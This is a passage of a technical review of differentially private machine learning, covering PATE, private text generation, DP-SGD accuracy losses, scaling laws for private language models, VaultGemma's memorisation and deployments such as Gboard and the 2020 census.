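| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income from census data (Adult) | 250 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols (Glyph) | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The text of the paper gives different figures for Glyph, an accuracy of 73.5% at ε = 1.02. With either set of figures, the loss of accuracy is much larger than on the other tasks. Glyph had 65 million training images, but at least 10% of the labels were wrong and some symbols were five times as common as others. Papernot and colleagues suspect that rare symbols need more queries and that mislabelled images make the teachers disagree. They also tried querying the teachers only about images for which the student's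 prediction was uncertain or differed from theirs. This reduced ε to 0.84, with an accuracy of 73.2%.

The "public" examples in the experiments came from the same dataset as the private ones, an advantage that a real developer may lack. A hospital without unlabelled records it can treat as public would have to use data from elsewhere, and the student would probably learn less.

### Is it better to train privately?

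In 2020, Van der Maaten and Hannun published what they described as the first empirical comparison of private prediction with private training. They tested linear classifiers on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying ε, δ and the number of answers. For private prediction, they either added noise to a linear model's scores or used an ensemble vote. The vote drew a class at random, with probability proportional to e^(βv) for a class with v votes, instead of adding Gaussian noise. A smaller β gives more privacy.

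At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the vote was the most accurate method for linear models up to about 80 answers. At δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD and another private training method, which adds a random term to the loss, did at least as well as the vote for any number of answers. Adding noise to the scores did poorly throughout. For the convolutional network at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD was better for about five answers or more. The vote was better only when ε was large and there were few answers.

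The size of the ensemble, only 16 models, largely explains the result on CIFAR-10. For ten answers at ε = 1, β is 0.1, so even if all 16 models agree, the vote returns their choice only e^1.6/(e^1.6 + 9) = 35% of the time. An ensemble of 250 would have had much clearer majorities, but each model would have trained on only 200 images. Van der Maaten and Hannun also assumed the worst-case privacy loss for every answer, and they suggested that accounting like PATE's could narrow the gap. Their result is good evidence against private prediction when there are many queries. Among linear models, the vote compared best on small training sets, and other methods gained more from extra data. But the ensemble stayed at 256 models as the data grew, so the study does not show how a larger ensemble would perform.

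*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) seemed to find the opposite. It compared noise added at five points, from the inputs to the predictions, and noise on the votes reduced accuracy least on all three datasets. But the Laplace noise was scaled to 1/ε per vote, which is the right scale for a single answer, while the same ε for noisy gradients covers any number of answers. The unprotected models were also weak, reaching at most 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Membership inference tended to work better against the votes. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the attack's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by up to 5 percentage points with noisy votes, and by 1.6 points with noisy gradients at ε = 10.

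Newer theory suggests that the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the square root of the number of queries, T. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) gives a method whose data requirement grows only as a power of ln T, provided that nobody chooses queries in response to earlier answers. A second method allows queries that depend on earlier answers, for classifiers that divide the space with a flat boundary. Ignoring constants, the first method's growth of about (ln T)^3.5 is larger than √T until T reaches about two billion, so the result matters more as theory than for systems in use.

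### Language models: every token is an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token is a separate release. A PATE-style budget of 1,000 answers would cover only five replies of 200 tokens. The vocabulary is also much larger than any list of classes PATE has handled. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

Most methods for language models add no noise to the scores and rely on the randomness already in sampling. A language model normally draws each token at random according to a list of probabilities. If no single record can change those probabilities by more than a small factor, the draw itself is differentially private.

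PMixED, which James Flemings and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes an ensemble of models on separate parts of the private text. For each token, it uses only a random selection of the models, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. It moves each selected model's probabilities towards a public model's until they are within a set distance, averages them, and samples the token from the result. The more tokens the privacy budget has to cover, the closer every model must stay to the public one, so in a long enough run the private data has almost no effect on the output.

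*InvisibleInk*, by Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), needs no private training. It puts the private texts into the prompt of an ordinary language model and asks for a similar text, which makes it suitable for generating synthetic data. For each new token it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model once without any private text to get public scores for every token.
2. Run it once with each of B private texts, and subtract the public scores from the results.
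3. Clip each difference to between −C and C, average the differences, and add the average to the public scores.
4. Draw a token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature.

Subtracting the public scores uses less of the privacy budget. A text changes the scores much less than general knowledge of the language does, so a limit of about C = 1 leaves more than 95% of the differences intact. An earlier method needed a limit of about 8.

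One private text can change any averaged score by at most C/B, and a text of T tokens has a total privacy loss of

ρ = T · (C/B)²/(2τ²).

This is the same expression as for T Gaussian releases, with C/B as the sensitivity and the temperature in place of the noise scale. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with 500 tokens, seven private texts and τ = 1.1, C is about 0.6. The seven texts together can multiply the weight of any token by at most about 1.7. With a smaller privacy budget, the output approaches that of the public model.

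Vinod and colleagues tested *InvisibleInk* on hospital discharge notes with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. They scored the output with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles the real ones. At ε = 10, *InvisibleInk* scored about 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 model runs per token. The earlier method, from 2024, used much more computation, scoring 70% to 72% with 64 to 128 runs. The public model scored 68.6% without any private notes, so the private data improved the score by only a few points.

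Generating more texts does not use up more of the privacy budget here, because each private text contributes to only one synthetic text. Instead, the size of the dataset limits how many synthetic texts can be generated. A collection of 1,013 court cases can produce about 8 synthetic texts from batches of 127 cases, or about 140 from batches of seven.

### Grouping similar texts

The average of a batch of unrelated texts resembles none of them, so Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, first sort the private texts into groups by topic. Finding the groups in the private data needs too much noise to work well, so they take the group centres from public Wikipedia text. They then use a small part of the privacy budget, about ε = 0.1, for noisy counts that show which groups are large enough to use.

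They then replace the average score for each token with the median, and draw the token as before. Removing one text can move the median no further than the next score in sorted order. When the texts in a batch lead to similar predictions, that distance is small and the token adds little privacy loss, as in PATE when the teachers agree.

With averages and a budget of ε = 10, grouping raised the MAUVE score from 63% to 69% on news articles, from 42% to 45% on restaurant and business reviews, and from 61% to 72% on *New York Times* articles. With medians, the scores were 71%, 46% and 68%, and the measured ε was 2.5, 2.3 and 5.1. Two changes unrelated to privacy made a bigger difference. Amin and colleagues raised the score on news articles from 16% to 63% by using a base model instead of one tuned to follow instructions and by putting two examples in each prompt.

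The values of ε for the median are not directly comparable with a budget of 10, because they depend on both the private data and the output, and the program can calculate them only after generating the text. An organisation that must promise a particular ε in advance would need to stop the program when the privacy loss reached that limit, and the stopping point could reveal something about the data.

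### Setting the noise by disagreement

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, September 2026) uses Gaussian noise but guarantees PAC privacy instead of differential privacy. PAC privacy sets the noise according to how much the output varies across possible datasets, rather than the worst case.

The experiment starts with 2,064 private records, nearly all of them Wikipedia articles, and forms 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64. A copy of GPT-2 is fine-tuned on each subset. The system then picks one subset at random as the "real" one and aims to hide which it picked. For each token, a public model supplies 200 candidates, and each of the 128 models votes for one. The system adds Gaussian noise to the real model's vote and publishes the candidate with the highest resulting score. If all the models agree, the vote reveals nothing about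 which is real, so the system adds no noise.

When the models split between two tokens, with a share p on one side, the variance of the noise along the line between the two votes is

p(1 − p)/b,

where b is the budget per token, a limit on how much information the token may carry about the real subset. After each token, the system updates the probability that an attacker could assign to each subset, and weights the votes accordingly. The limits add up, so T tokens carry at most bT. For b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, the total is 0.00023, and an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a record is in the real subset can reach at most 51.08%.

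At that setting, the noise for an even split has a standard deviation of about 33,000, while the two votes are only √2 apart, so the choice between the two tokens is effectively random. Accuracy still falls only slightly. When the models always chose their most likely token, the public model predicted the next word correctly 38.2% of the time, a model fine-tuned on all the articles 43.9%, and the private system 42.4%. The private system therefore kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning, or 84% when the models sampled tokens at random in the usual way. Most of the loss came from training each model on half the data, and the loss from noise was too small to measure reliably.

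All 128 models agreed on 83% of tokens. On most of the others, none of them predicted the right token, so choosing at random did no harm. When at least one did, the majority was right only about half the time. With a stronger model, the majority would probably be right more often, and choosing at random would do more harm. The tests used one small model and one set of articles. Running 128 models also made generation five times slower than running one.

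### The comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with their own implementation of PMixED, using the same articles. They set both so that a membership attack could be right at most 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 1, and measured how much of its noise-free advantage over the public model each ensemble kept. Their system kept 98% at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million, even under the more generous of two conversions of its privacy budget. At a million tokens, it answered 85% of queries from the public model alone.

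The test put PMixED at a disadvantage by allowing at most 32 models and 2,064 records, whereas the published version used 80 models and a much larger corpus. The more serious problem is that the matched figure of 73.1% refers to two different privacy guarantees.

PMixED guarantees differential privacy, which holds for any dataset and covers whether a person's record was used at all. PAC privacy gives an average guarantee over an assumed secret, here the random choice of one subset out of 128. It assumes that an attacker may know the whole pool and all 128 models. Someone whose record is in the pool has influenced 64 of the models that vote on every token, and the guarantee hides only whether the real model is one of those 64. Because the guarantee is an average, the total of 0.00023 would also permit a system that revealed the real subset outright once in about 21,000 runs, although this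 one does not work that way.

The difference is clearest with memorised text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted test strings in the pool. The models did not memorise the strings unaided, so the researchers forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a string to vote for its next token. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real subset contained the string. But the system still published the memorised token about half the time whether or not it did, because the vote was evenly split and the noise decided the result. Each trial released one token, so the test does not show how often a long string would appear in full. Differential privacy with a small ε and δ would have kept the token rare if the models would almost never produce it without the record containing the string. Restricting the output to the public model's 200 candidates blocked strings made of improbable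 tokens, but a phone number or a diagnosis can consist entirely of ordinary ones.

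## How much accuracy do models trained with the noise lose?

A model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of queries without additional noise, because DP-SGD adds all the noise to the gradients during training. That noise makes the model less accurate. The loss in accuracy depends heavily on whether the developer could start from a model already trained on public data.

### Image classifiers trained from scratch

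Researchers have mostly measured the loss on CIFAR-10, where a good network trained without noise classifies about 95% of test images correctly. In 2021 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed that fixed, hand-designed features could beat the ones that private networks learned. Their features came from ScatterNet, a set of wavelet filters that needs no training and therefore no noise. A small private network trained on these features reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3.

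A year later, Soham De and colleagues trained a 40-layer model that reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, where the previous best, according to DeepMind (2022), was 71.7%. They used larger batches and replaced batch normalisation, which mixes information between the images in a batch and so makes it impossible to bound one image's influence. They also averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping, which steadies the gradient without raising the sensitivity. Averaging the model's parameters over many steps also helped, and because this is post-processing, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that such changes together raised accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7%.

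The best results have improved little since then. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, list 82.5% as the best accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without other data. For ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they list 39.2%, about half the accuracy of a similar network trained in the ordinary way.

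Some of the reported progress is also unreliable. Bao and Bindschaedler reran 11 recent techniques and reproduced the published results of all of them, but only seven gave the full claimed improvement on other datasets or with other networks. Noise makes the results of private training vary more from run to run, so a single lucky run can look like a record. One pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training, which discourages researchers from repeating their runs.

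Much recent work changes how the model uses the noisy gradient. For example, an optimiser called Muon adjusts each matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares Muon with DP-SGD on ImageNet, running each three times with the same network, batch size and number of passes. At ε = 8, accuracy was 27.3% with Muon and 24.6% with DP-SGD. The gain is clear but modest, and both figures are well below the 39.2% record. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) tests a private version of another optimiser and reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to that of DP-SGD.

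*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning* (2026) found that every private optimiser tested did best with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 examples, 10 to 100 times the size preferred for ordinary training. Its privacy accounting leaves out the search for good settings, as is common in the field, so the stated ε would be too low for a developer who did that search on private data.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent CIFAR-10 accuracy, 88.2% at ε = 4, and 83.0% at ε = 1, but its guarantee is weaker because it treats the labels as public and protects only the images. The method randomises the model's predicted probabilities during training and adds no separate noise to the gradients. This may not protect even the images, because backpropagation computes each update from the image's activations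 in every layer as well as from the predictions, and noise on the predictions does not hide those activations.

### What public data adds

De and colleagues also fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, which they treated as public data. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the networks they trained from scratch, all at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
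|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowers the accuracy of the network trained from scratch by 25 points and that of the pretrained one by only 2. A pretrained network already has useful features, so private training only has to adjust them, and the noise does less damage. The same approach worked on ImageNet itself, where a network pretrained on a huge internal collection of images reached 83.8% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and 86.7% at ε = 8. The best model trained without noise had 91% at the time.

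Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to this line of work in a position paper. One of their objections is that two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, show the same kinds of everyday objects, so a model trained on the public data has little left to learn from the "private" data. People who need privacy tend to have other kinds of data, such as medical scans, which are scarce on the web.

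Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, tested the objection on two medical datasets. EyePACS contains photographs of retinas, which the model must grade for diabetic damage. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method on EyePACS | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ScatterNet features and a small network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
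| Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Pretraining on everyday photographs clearly helps on retinal images too, although far less at ε = 1 than it does on CIFAR-10. The table also shows that the measured loss depends heavily on which non-private model is used for comparison. With the same network and a similar recipe, privacy at ε = 8 lowers the AUC by 0.03. But the best published model without privacy has an AUC of 0.95, so a clinic that insisted on private training with these methods would give up about 0.14. Some of that gap probably comes from the study's choice of networks and short training runs.

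Several techniques that had worked on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the medical images. Averaging over altered copies of each image generally helped with chest X-rays but not with retinas. A model pretrained on two billion captioned web images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without seeing any of the benchmark's training images, so CIFAR-10 is nearly useless for judging private fine-tuning of such models. The same model scored 0.59 and 0.51 on the two medical sets.

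For chest X-rays, the benefit of public data varies with the starting point. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting weights on five X-ray collections. Private models that started from random weights stayed near chance, scoring between 0.50 and 0.57 even at ε = 9, while those that started from ImageNet weights scored 0.61 to 0.79. But random weights are an easy baseline to beat. On CheXpert, one of the five collections, Mokhtari and colleagues got 0.78 at ε = 1 with either ScatterNet features or ImageNet pretraining. Leonard Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier reached 0.86 at ε = 1 by pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet.

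These guarantees cover single images. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays of 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient, so a typical patient is less protected than the stated ε suggests.

### Is public data really public?

The position paper also criticises the public data themselves. People post text and pictures on the web for particular purposes, and others post about them without asking. A model trained on such data may memorise a phone number or an address, and private fine-tuning afterwards doesn't remove it. *VaultGemma* makes the same argument against relying on private fine-tuning alone, and warns that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

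Defenders of fine-tuning can reply that the guarantee still holds for the data it covers. A hospital that adapts an existing public model protects its patients and adds no new risk for people whose web data the model had already absorbed. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) likewise defines the threat as the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset. The reply is sound as long as the developer says which data the guarantee covers, but it does not address the objection of people who never agreed to have their data used in pretraining.

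Another response is to pretrain on data that contain no people. Xinyu Tang and colleagues taught a network basic visual features using images generated from random processes, then trained it privately on CIFAR-10. Bao and Bindschaedler list this method's accuracy as 72.3% at ε = 1, compared with the 56.8% that De and colleagues reached from scratch. Language has no comparable substitute, because a language model has to learn facts and vocabulary as well as general patterns. A developer who wants to protect everyone in a language model's training data therefore has to pretrain with noise.

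### Scaling laws for private language models

Pretraining is expensive, so developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs, to decide how to divide their computing budget between the size of the model and the amount of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out the private version. Its central quantity is the noise-batch ratio. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the gradients and then divides by the batch size B, so with a clipping limit of 1 the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of

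σ/B,

where σ is the noise multiplier. The multiplier determines privacy, but the model learns from the average, so the ratio is a better guide to accuracy.

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 different noise-batch ratios, using batches of 1,024 sequences throughout. They then fitted the loss as a function of the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio. To predict the loss at any other batch size, they use a privacy accountant to calculate the ratio required for a target ε, then apply the fitted function. This method assumes that batch size affects the loss only through the ratio, which is reasonable because the privacy noise is usually much larger than the random variation between batches. However, the method may understate the benefit of large batches.

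A rough calculation shows why batch size matters so much. For a model with a billion parameters, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a batch of 1,024, the noise in the average gradient has a length of √10⁹ × 0.614/1,024, or about 19, while the average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than 1. Increasing the batch to 518,000 reduces the noise's length to about 0.04.

Larger batches need more computation, and the money has to come from somewhere. The number of arithmetic operations in training is about

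6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps.

With the same amount of compute, halving the number of parameters allows a batch twice as large, which halves the noise-batch ratio. The noise vector also has half as many coordinates, and together these changes make it about 2.8 times shorter for the same noise multiplier. A smaller model can learn less, but the reduction in noise often outweighs that loss. With data from 100 million people and 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws.

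Under ordinary scaling laws, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter usually works better when ε is between 1 and 10. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training. With the right settings, training took 5 to 100 times less computation than with some natural alternatives, at similar accuracy.

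### When a larger ε stops helping

A developer can lower the noise-batch ratio by accepting a larger ε, using larger batches or collecting more data, but increasing any one of these eventually stops helping unless the others increase too. Suppose 100 million people each contribute one sequence, and training takes 16,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁸.

With a batch of 1,024, most people's sequences never enter a batch, so sampling already provides much of the protection. The noise only has to hide a sequence when it appears. By a rough estimate, σ must be about 0.52 at ε = 1 and 0.33 at ε = 9. Raising ε from 1 to 9 therefore gives up most of the privacy guarantee but removes only about a third of the noise, and a larger batch would help far more than raising ε.

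With very large batches the position is reversed. As an earlier section explained, σ then has to grow in proportion to the batch, and the ratio settles at about

√T/(μn)

for T steps and n people. In the example this floor is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1, and no amount of extra computation spent on larger batches gets below it. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 9 now reduces the noise more than sevenfold, and doubling the number of people halves it.

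The fitted laws show the same limit. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought almost no improvement, and the best model at that point had 114 million parameters. Ordinary training keeps improving with more computation at these scales. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations.

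### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. It was then the largest openly available model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. These settings give ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

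Those figures imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is four passes over the data and some 53,000 tokens per parameter. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical, and trained on 2,048 of its specialised chips. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the scaling laws hold beyond the small BERT models.

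*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |
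| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 33 |

The loss is largest in general knowledge, where VaultGemma correctly answers fewer than a third as many questions as Gemma 3. On the harder science questions, it barely beats guessing. Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That slightly overstates how useful the private models are, since GPT-2 scores 9 points higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag and 13 points higher on ARC-Challenge.

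Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the noise alone. A fair test would compare VaultGemma with a model of the same design, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation but without clipping or noise. Google has not published such a model.

The closest available match for VaultGemma is Gemma 2 2B, which shares its data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked both models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program then split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 49.4%. GPT-2 scored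 39.1% on science topics, about the same as VaultGemma, even though the articles date from after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

Larger private models do not seem to have followed VaultGemma. It was still the leading example of differential privacy at production scale in June 2026, when Sinha, one of its developers, spoke about private training at a conference.

### What VaultGemma remembers

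VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If a fact appears in only one sequence, the model should answer almost as if it had never seen that fact, but it can learn a fact that appears in many. Google says that protecting each user would be better where the data can be matched to users.

In Google's memorisation test, VaultGemma never reproduced the next 50 tokens when given the start of a training excerpt, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did. But the excerpts were sampled uniformly, so most had probably appeared only once or a few times in the training data.

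In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on repeated text, where its privacy guarantee is weakest. They used about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection that probably overlaps with VaultGemma's training data. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of similar size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

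The two tests are compatible because the guarantee weakens as a passage is repeated. At ε = 2 per sequence, it is only ε = 10 for a passage with five copies, and it gives no meaningful protection to one with hundreds. Private training reduced the copying of common text by about 30% and seems to have nearly eliminated the copying of rare text, which is more likely to be personal. Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for contact details of people with common first names. Two of the 200 answers contained information that matched a real person, but without the training data nobody can tell whether the model had memorised it.

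### Fine-tuning and false statements

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same model with and without privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and 355 articles on AI and science created after its training data ended. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The model then wrote its own articles on the AI and science topics, and the table shows the share of claims in them that were correct.

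| GPT-J 6B | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private fine-tuning scored 3 to 6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, which had added only 4 to 5 points. At ε = 8, the private model kept about a third of that gain on science and none on AI. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's earlier knowledge. The program's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters, but the raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

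When the private model had failed to learn a fact, it usually stated something false rather than leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads probability over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, records how well the model predicts real text and can miss this problem. The private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while making more false statements, so studies that report only perplexity may understate the loss of accuracy.

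### Who loses most

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that private training lowers accuracy most for groups that are small or already hard to classify. Their private model for guessing gender from photographs was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the non-private model. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) trained private models on hospital data for tasks such as reading chest X-rays and predicting which patients would die. Accuracy fell steeply, and the largest demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the models' predictions.

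An earlier section explained why any private method must lose accuracy on rare examples. DP-SGD adds two more causes of this loss, which need different remedies.

Clipping can favour the majority even without noise. Suppose that at some point in training, 90 examples each have a gradient of +1 and 10 examples from a small group each have a gradient of −9. The total is zero, so training without clipping would stop there. A clipping limit of 1 shrinks each of the small group's gradients to −1, and the total becomes +80. Training then continues to reduce the majority's errors while the small group's errors grow.

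Noise reduces accuracy more for small groups because they contribute less to the average gradient. A group that makes up 1% of the data can move that average by at most 1% of the clipping limit, but the noise in the average doesn't depend on the group's size. More data reduces this loss of accuracy, but not the bias from clipping.

To separate the effects of clipping and noise, researchers train a model with clipping alone and compare it with ordinary and fully private training. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses this design to study memorisation in four small language models, including VaultGemma. In an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues with invented facts, noise was the main obstacle to learning. With clipping but no noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that it saw once per pass over the data. With the same clipping and a noise multiplier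 of 0.7 (ε = 13), it learned none of them, not even those it saw 60 times per pass. The model was small and there were only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds may not apply to larger systems.

Clipping may be the main cause of unequal losses between demographic groups. Maria Esipova and colleagues (2022) found this in their experiments. Clipping caused the disparity because it changes the direction of the average gradient as well as its length. Their remedy scales nearly all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the balance between groups.

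Later studies suggest that the gap is not inevitable. Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues found that, with a network suited to DP-SGD, differences between groups shrank or hardly changed more often than they grew. Berrada and colleagues reported that their pretrained medical classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary models. In experiments on four tasks, Victor Hansen and colleagues found that privacy widened the gaps under ordinary training but narrowed them when the training objective gave extra weight to the group with the worst results. Much of the early unfairness may therefore have come from private models that performed poorly overall. However, these studies compare groups large enough to measure, and a model can treat those groups equally while still failing people whose records resemble nobody else's.

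## What has the noise cost in deployed systems?

Few operators have published how much the noise degrades their deployed models or statistics. The best evidence comes from Google's phone keyboard, which Google tests on its users, and from the 2020 US census, whose method outside researchers could check against earlier data. Most other operators have published no more than a privacy budget.

### A keyboard trained on people's phones

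Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests the next word using a small language model with a few million parameters. To train the model, each participating phone computes an update from what its owner has typed and sends only that update to Google. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the server clips the updates, sums those from at least 6,500 phones per round, and adds Gaussian noise with a noise multiplier of 7. The noise is correlated across rounds because independent noise would require sampling phones at random. Google can't do that, since a phone can take part only under certain conditions, such as while it is charging.

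The privacy unit is everything typed on one phone. The budget covers a single training run, but not tuning, choosing the final version or any later retraining. The launched models have ε between 4.5 and 13.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to μ between 0.7 and 1.9.

Google tested each new model on live users against the model it was replacing. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Previous model | Change in accuracy | Change in suggestions accepted | μ |
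|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | Neural network, not private | +0.11% | −0.39% | 1.6 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | Neural network, not private | +0.29% | +0.18% | 0.9 |
| Indian English | Neural network, not private | +0.40% | +0.19% | 1.5 |
| German | Counts of word sequences | +12.49% | +8.28% | 1.0 |
| European Portuguese | Counts of word sequences | +7.82% | +3.99% | 1.9 |

The first three rows suggest that users lost almost nothing when Google switched to private training, but they don't isolate the effect of the noise, because Google also pretrained the private models on public web text. Pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds of training and may have offset accuracy lost to the noise. Xu and colleagues don't compare the same model trained with and without noise. The large gains in German and European Portuguese come from replacing a much weaker kind of model.

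Smaller language communities got weaker privacy. European Portuguese had only about 830,000 phones, so the same phone could return after 54 rounds and take part up to eight times. This gave the highest ε, 13.7. One US English model drew on about 15 million phones, each taking part at most twice, and had an ε of 4.5.

In 2024 Shanshan Wu and colleagues at Google improved Gboard's pretraining by using a large language model to generate text that resembles phone typing. Pretraining on this text raised next-word accuracy by 19% to 23% before any private training, and the final model beat the earlier one in live tests. Both models were trained with differential privacy, so this comparison doesn't measure the noise's effect on performance either.

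### Advertising, health and finance

Advertising models predict whether someone will click on an ad or buy the product. In 2022 Carson Denison and colleagues at Google applied DP-SGD to these predictions and found that it could give useful accuracy. Ad data are hard to train on privately because clicks are rare and each example affects only a few rows of a very large table of parameters. Ordinary training updates only those rows, but DP-SGD adds noise to all of them, so every step has to process the whole table. In 2023 Badih Ghazi and colleagues showed how to choose the rows privately and add noise only to those, which left the gradients with up to a million times fewer nonzero entries at similar accuracy.

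Both groups worked with recorded data, and neither reported an effect on live ads or revenue. Measured losses from deployed health and financial services are even harder to find. The medical results in the previous section come from research datasets.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau publishes population counts for areas as small as a city block, and states use them to draw voting districts. For the 2020 census, it protected the counts with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole-number values. The privacy unit is one person's or one housing unit's record, and the privacy budget covers only the redistricting data release.

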